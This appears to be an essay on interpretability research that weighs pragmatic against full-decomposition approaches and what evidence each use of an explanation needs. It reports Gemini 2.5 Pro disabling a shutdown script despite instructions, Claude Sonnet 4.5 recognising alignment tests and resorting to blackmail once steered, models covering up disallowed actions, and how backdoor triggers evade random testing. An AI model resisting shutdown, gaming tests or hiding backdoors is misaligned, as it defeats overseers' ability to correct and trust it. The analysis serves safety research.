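Running every check on every explanation would take far too long, and many uses don't need it. The evidence needed depends on what someone plans to do with an explanation and what happens if it is wrong. The table below gives the grade of sameness that each of six uses seems to need. A false match means treating a substitute, an explanation or a second model as equivalent to the original when it isn't.

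| Use | What has to match | Cost of a false match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suggesting a hypothesis | Nothing yet, if an experiment on the original network comes next | A wasted experiment |
| Investigating an incident | Steps, on the prompt in question and close variants of it | Fixing the wrong cause, or dismissing real misalignment as a mistake |
| Editing a behaviour | Outputs on a broad dataset, apart from the intended change | Damage elsewhere, or the behaviour returns by another route |
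| Monitoring activations | No two parts; the signal has to track the behaviour on the inputs the model receives in use | Missed incidents and false alarms |
| Interpreting a large model through a small one | The algorithm, at a stated level of description | Wrong conclusions about the large model, with no sign of the error in the small one |
| Ruling out hidden behaviour | Outputs on all inputs, compared with a trusted model or a written rule | People rely on a model that someone can turn against them |

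### Hypotheses, incidents and edits

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes a project that used sparse autoencoders to study why models make up facts. The researchers found features that seemed to be active only on people and things the model knew about. They then steered the model by adding these features' directions to its activations or subtracting them. This made the model invent answers where it would have said "I don't know", or say "I don't know" to simple questions. The autoencoders didn't have to be accurate to suggest a useful hypothesis, because the steering experiment tested it on the model itself.

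An incident usually calls for more verification, because people want to know why the model acted as it did. The same team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted shutdown. While solving a series of maths problems in a terminal, the model learned that the computer would shut down before it could finish them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and let the computer shut down. When the team added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied.

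This is good evidence about how to stop the behaviour, but weaker evidence that the model had no preference for staying on, because a clear instruction might also override a weak preference. Scheduling the shutdown for after the last problem could separate the two explanations. Confusion about the task should then cause no resistance, but a preference for staying on still might.

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, edited how Claude 3.5 Haiku responds to signs of harmful intent. The model answered all 129 of their two-option questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance, when they added a sentence suggesting that the user would use the answer to cause harm. They traced the drop to features for harm and refusal, which together lowered the model's attention to the right answer. Steering against a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%.

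Since they made the edit in Haiku itself, the 93% doesn't depend on how faithful their features are. But a refusal feature presumably affects other requests too, so anyone who wanted to keep this edit would have to check that the model still refuses what it should.

Using an edit to measure a model's behaviour requires more evidence than using it to fix that behaviour. Anthropic's alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found a misalignment rate of 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction associated with being in a test, the rate rose to about 8%. That figure describes real use only if the steered model in a test behaves like the unsteered model outside one, which is hard to check. Nanda, Engels and colleagues report that subtracting several other directions also stopped the model from mentioning tests but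 didn't make it resort to blackmail, so the measured rate depends partly on the direction chosen. The experiment still gave Anthropic good reason to distrust the 0% result.

### Monitors and small models

A monitor can work even if we don't know how the model produces the behaviour being monitored. Suppose a probe catches 99% of deceptive conversations and also flags 1% of the others. We can measure both rates on labelled examples. If one conversation in 10,000 involves deception, then in a million conversations the probe catches 99 of the 100 deceptive ones and raises 9,999 false alarms.

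The rates may change when the inputs do. A lie detector that responds only to explicit thoughts like "I should lie now" would do very well on a benchmark full of such thoughts but miss strategic deception. The DeepMind team had expected probes built from sparse autoencoder features to perform better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. Monitors built from interpretable parts therefore still need to be tested on new kinds of input.

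Some newer monitors produce text. For example, Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its activations into readable sentences. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, objects that the translator can hallucinate the thoughts it is supposed to report, and that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to the translation. This seems a good reason to treat the translations as hypotheses. People may also be slower to notice an error in a fluent sentence than in a probe's score, because the sentence is easier to believe.

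Studying a small model in place of a large one saves work only if the two share an algorithm. Sun and Toneva concluded that two Pythia models do on one task. Repeating a few of the most important interventions on the large model is a sensible precaution, and it takes much less work than interpreting that model from scratch. The DeepMind team holds projects on toy models and GPT-2 Small to a higher standard because findings from those models may not generalise. Carrying over a method is safer than carrying over a finding, because researchers can test the method again on the new model.

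### Why two laboratories changed their priorities

On 1 December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that their team had moved from complete reverse engineering to what they call pragmatic interpretability. They now choose problems that matter for the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence and measure progress on "proxy tasks", which are done on current models and stand in for goals about future ones.

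One of their reasons is that models have become more interesting to study. They now show signs of scheming, reward hacking and awareness of tests, which earlier models didn't. Another is disappointment with the progress of ambitious work, including their own. They list several obstacles:

- superposition, especially across layers
- long interactions with sampling and tool use, which make the overall algorithm much more complex
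- approximation errors in sparse autoencoders and similar methods, with no sign that these will go away
- self-repair
- the cost of inherently interpretable models, which shows no sign of falling far enough for use at the frontier

Their experience with sparse autoencoders seems to have influenced them strongly. They spent much of 2024 on the method and measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. The scores improved, but nobody could say what a lower but still nonzero error made possible. They say they learned far more from trying the features on tasks. The features were useful for discovering unexpected things, but worked poorly for tasks such as making a model forget dangerous knowledge.

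They call ambitious work one bet among several and don't think it should stop, but they argue that an additional researcher would probably achieve more with the pragmatic approach.

Anthropic had been more closely associated with the ambitious goal. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, once described the aim as a very precise MRI that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team had substantially shifted its priorities over the past year. The team had long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into parts, but it now focuses more on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing models at other levels of abstraction.

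Lindsey says safety staff already need interpretability to understand misaligned behaviour, to catch it during training and use, and to predict how training will shape a model. Lindsey adds that models have engaged in serious misconduct, including cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to cover up disallowed actions, and that investigating such incidents often depends on knowing what the model was "thinking" at the time.

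He also worries that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. This weakens part of the DeepMind team's case from a year earlier. In the shutdown investigation, the team found the likely explanation by reading what Gemini wrote, so they didn't investigate further. If a model didn't write down the relevant thoughts, researchers would have to examine its internals, and they would have less to check their findings against.

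### The case for full decomposition

Leo Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, defends the original goal. Gao was one of the OpenAI researchers who trained the weight-sparse transformers, but presents the post as a personal opinion. Gao argues, among other things, that some hypotheses, such as whether or not a model is scheming, are very hard to tell apart from the outside. Gao compares outside tests to adding print statements to a faulty program, which reveal only a little each, while a programmer who opens a debugger often finds several wrong assumptions at once.

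Gao also argues that AGI will probably look very different from current models. Researchers who understand why a safety method works have a better idea of which changes would break it, while those who only know that it has worked so far may get no warning before it fails.

Gao cites smaller circuits as evidence of progress. The heads in the indirect object circuit have 1,664 channels in total, while circuits for behaviours of roughly similar complexity in the weight-sparse models need about six channels and neurons. These smaller circuits also pass a slightly harder test, in which the researchers replace everything outside the circuit with its average over all the pretraining text instead of over the task's prompts.

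Gao acknowledges that the comparison isn't quite fair, because the sparse models were new and built for the purpose. Gao suggests tying a sparse model to part of an existing model on a narrow range of text. The sparse model would then be a substitute for that part, so it would need the same checks as a transcoder. Gao also hopes that a fully interpretable GPT-1 would teach researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2. That would require the methods to carry over, but not necessarily the circuits.

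There is still more argument than evidence about whether mechanistic knowledge carries over to new models. In the proofs about group operations, the best description gave strong guarantees for fewer than half of the networks, even though all the networks had the same task and design. Frontier models differ from their successors in many more ways than those networks differed from each other.

Others support the ambitious side for different reasons. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a Stanford blog post, notes that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and biologists haven't given up on understanding those. Cammarata thinks the outlook is much better than he had feared because most neurons are readable. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research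 that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in that work during talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. This shows commercial interest, but it isn't evidence that the work is right.

A commenter on the DeepMind post objects to choosing research by its expected impact, arguing that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be used and might have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to have an impact within ten years. Another commenter replies that the vast majority of progress is incremental. Both can be right, since the first describes rare breakthroughs and the second describes the usual case.

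### No agreed definition of success

The two sides would judge the same result differently. The steering direction that changed Sonnet 4.5's test results came from a single pair of prompts. The DeepMind team counts it as a success because it solved a problem that mattered, but it would score close to nothing as an explanation of the model. The team wants to judge ambitious work by its results on tasks too. Gao would judge it by whether circuits are necessary and sufficient under causal scrubbing or a stricter test. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures Gao's side can think of.

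A commenter on Gao's post asks what full understanding would mean. The commenter argues that a person can't hold every detail of a large model in their head. Even to answer one question at a time, they would have to show that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates the answer. If good but fallible arguments are enough, it is unclear how the ambitious approach differs from the pragmatic one. Gao admits there is no watertight definition, but points out that AI capabilities have advanced quickly without an agreed definition of AGI.

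That answer is good enough for deciding what to work on next, since researchers can tell that one circuit is smaller or more faithful than another. It doesn't help someone decide whether a model is safe to release. A more useful goal for that decision might be to trace a fault to a mechanism, change the mechanism with predictable effects, and prove that the change preserves the model's other behaviour on a specified set of inputs. Someone could test whether each part of this goal has been met, although the last is far out of reach for large models.

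### Claims that practical success cannot support

Pragmatic work doesn't require verified mechanisms when researchers directly measure the result that matters. If steering reduces a behaviour and broad tests show no damage, a wrong theory of why it works does little harm until conditions change. A wrong theory of why a monitor works also does little harm while the data are familiar. But to support a claim about why a model did something, researchers need interventions that distinguish between the rival explanations.

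Showing that a model has no backdoor is different, because no number of passed ordinary tests can establish it. Suppose a model passes a million random test prompts. If its failure rate on such prompts is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^1,000,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 in a million. We can therefore be fairly confident that the model fails on fewer than 3 in a million prompts of that kind. But an attacker doesn't choose prompts at random. The trigger could be one particular sequence of five tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ such sequences, so the tests would almost certainly have missed it.

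Researchers can also practise on models with planted secrets. In one proxy task that the DeepMind team recommends, some researchers train a hidden goal into a model and others try to find it. Suppose a method finds 90% of planted backdoors and never raises a false alarm, and we think a new model has a 10% chance of containing a backdoor. If the method finds nothing, that chance falls to about 1%. But if real attackers hide their backdoors so well that the method finds only 10% of them, the chance falls only to about 9%. We can't learn from the practice models which detection rate applies to real backdoors.

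Verifying circuits one behaviour at a time doesn't rule out backdoors either, because it only shows that a circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour someone has already identified. Ruling out an unknown backdoor requires either an account of everything the network does or a proof about its outputs that covers inputs containing the trigger. Comparing the network with a clean copy could help, but people who download a model rarely have one. They can reasonably report which triggers they searched for, by what method, and how often that method found backdoors designed to evade it.
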